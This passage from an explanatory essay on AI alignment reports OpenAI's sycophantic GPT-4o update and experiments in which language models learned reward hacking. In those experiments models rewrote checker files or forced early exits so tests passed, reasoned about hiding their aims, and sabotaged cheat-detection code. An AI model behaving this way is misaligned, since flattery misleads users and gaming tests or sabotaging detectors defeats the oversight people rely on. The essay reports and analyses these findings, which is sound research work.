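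Language models can also pick up approval-like behaviour from their training text, which was written by people who care what others think. Byrnes accepts that the models behave to some extent as though they had Approval Reward, and attributes this to imitation. He takes no side on whether this behaviour will last as the models become more capable, because he doesn't expect them to lead to AGI. An agent that learned mainly from reward would not behave this way unless programmers deliberately designed it to, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that.

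### When thumbs-up became a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not publish an experiment showing how much the ratings contributed.

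The model did well on the company's standard tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The users' response was a poor check on the thumbs-up reward because both measured much the same thing. People who enjoy flattery will click thumbs-up when a model flatters them and also prefer that model in a trial. The expert testers gave better evidence because they were judging something else.

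OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would probably help a chatbot, since users may tire of flattery. Byrnes expects it to make a much more powerful agent worse, because an agent that wanted people's eventual approval might try to brainwash them, whereas one that wanted immediate approval would be sycophantic.

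### What a model learns from cheating

A model that learns to exploit its reward might also become worse in other ways. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025. They gave a language model documents describing ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be cheated in those ways. One trick was to make the program exit early so that the tests recorded a success.

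The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to behave badly on tasks where cheating would earn no reward. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear well-intentioned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Further training on human ratings of ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working on tasks by itself.

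In another version, the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable. The model received the same reward for cheating and still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers think that a model trained on human text associates cheating with other wrongdoing unless it has permission to cheat. Perhaps similarly, what the nursery-school children learned from receiving a certificate for drawing depended on whether they had been promised it.

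The experiment shows that such a spread is possible. It doesn't show that the spread is common, because the researchers taught the model about cheating and chose tasks where cheating would work.

Later work supports part of the finding. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle along with the file that checks the answer. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by rewriting the file. Only two of eight small models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone.

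The researchers then gave the other models 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model and repeated the training. They had kept every example that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2 per cent, fewer than 200, that passed by cheating. Two of the models ended up cheating more than 96 per cent of the time, while one of similar size hardly cheated. The cheating also carried over to other programming problems, but the researchers tested for this only in programming, so the results don't show whether the models had become deceptive or hostile more generally.

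*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that more reinforcement learning did not correct such failures. It attributes them to training capable models on imperfect rewards, not to particular training choices. The mostly honest models in the puzzle experiment suggest that what a model learned beforehand also matters a great deal.

### Can learned moral concepts cover new situations?

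Byrnes doubts that an agent could rely on moral concepts without innate signals behind them. Suppose programmers find the concept of "helpfulness" in an agent's network and make it very desirable. The agent then meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist whom it could talk out of his faith. This might make him happier, but he hasn't asked for it and would hate the idea, so only part of what "helpful" means applies.

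A person in this position can imagine the conversation from several angles and notice how each one feels. In Byrnes's view, she is consulting her innate social reactions, even if she thinks she is only working out what "helpful" means. The agent has no such reactions, so it might settle the question almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace "helpfulness" with more precise concepts that it has no reason to care about.

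Millidge objected in the comments that current models already do what Byrnes says they can't. Anthropic's Claude Opus, for example, can use its moral intuitions to reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations. He thinks it acquired these intuitions from human writing about morality and from later training on a set of written principles. Millidge would rather be ruled by something with Claude Opus's morality than by a randomly chosen human.

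Byrnes anticipated part of this objection. A language model may give a sensible answer about a strange future technology, but the question isn't really new to the model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He thinks truly new situations will come, just as today's world would have been new to an ancient Egyptian.

But he also conceded that he might have been thinking about the problem the wrong way. He called today's language models "basically fine", mainly because they imitate people. He expects this to change if training relies more on reinforcement learning, or if a new kind of AI doesn't imitate people at all. So they disagree more about how long imitation will keep shaping future models than about current ones.

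Millidge also doubts that people cope well with truly new moral situations. One of his examples is that, by an ancient Egyptian's standards, we are very bad at worshipping the sun god Ra. Slavery is a stronger example, since the Quakers of 1688 mostly still tolerated it despite having innate signals to consult.

Testing what a model would do without innate signals is hard because its training text already contains so many people's answers. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1688, show it the Germantown petition and see whether it was persuaded. But so little text survives from before then that the model might be too weak to follow the argument.
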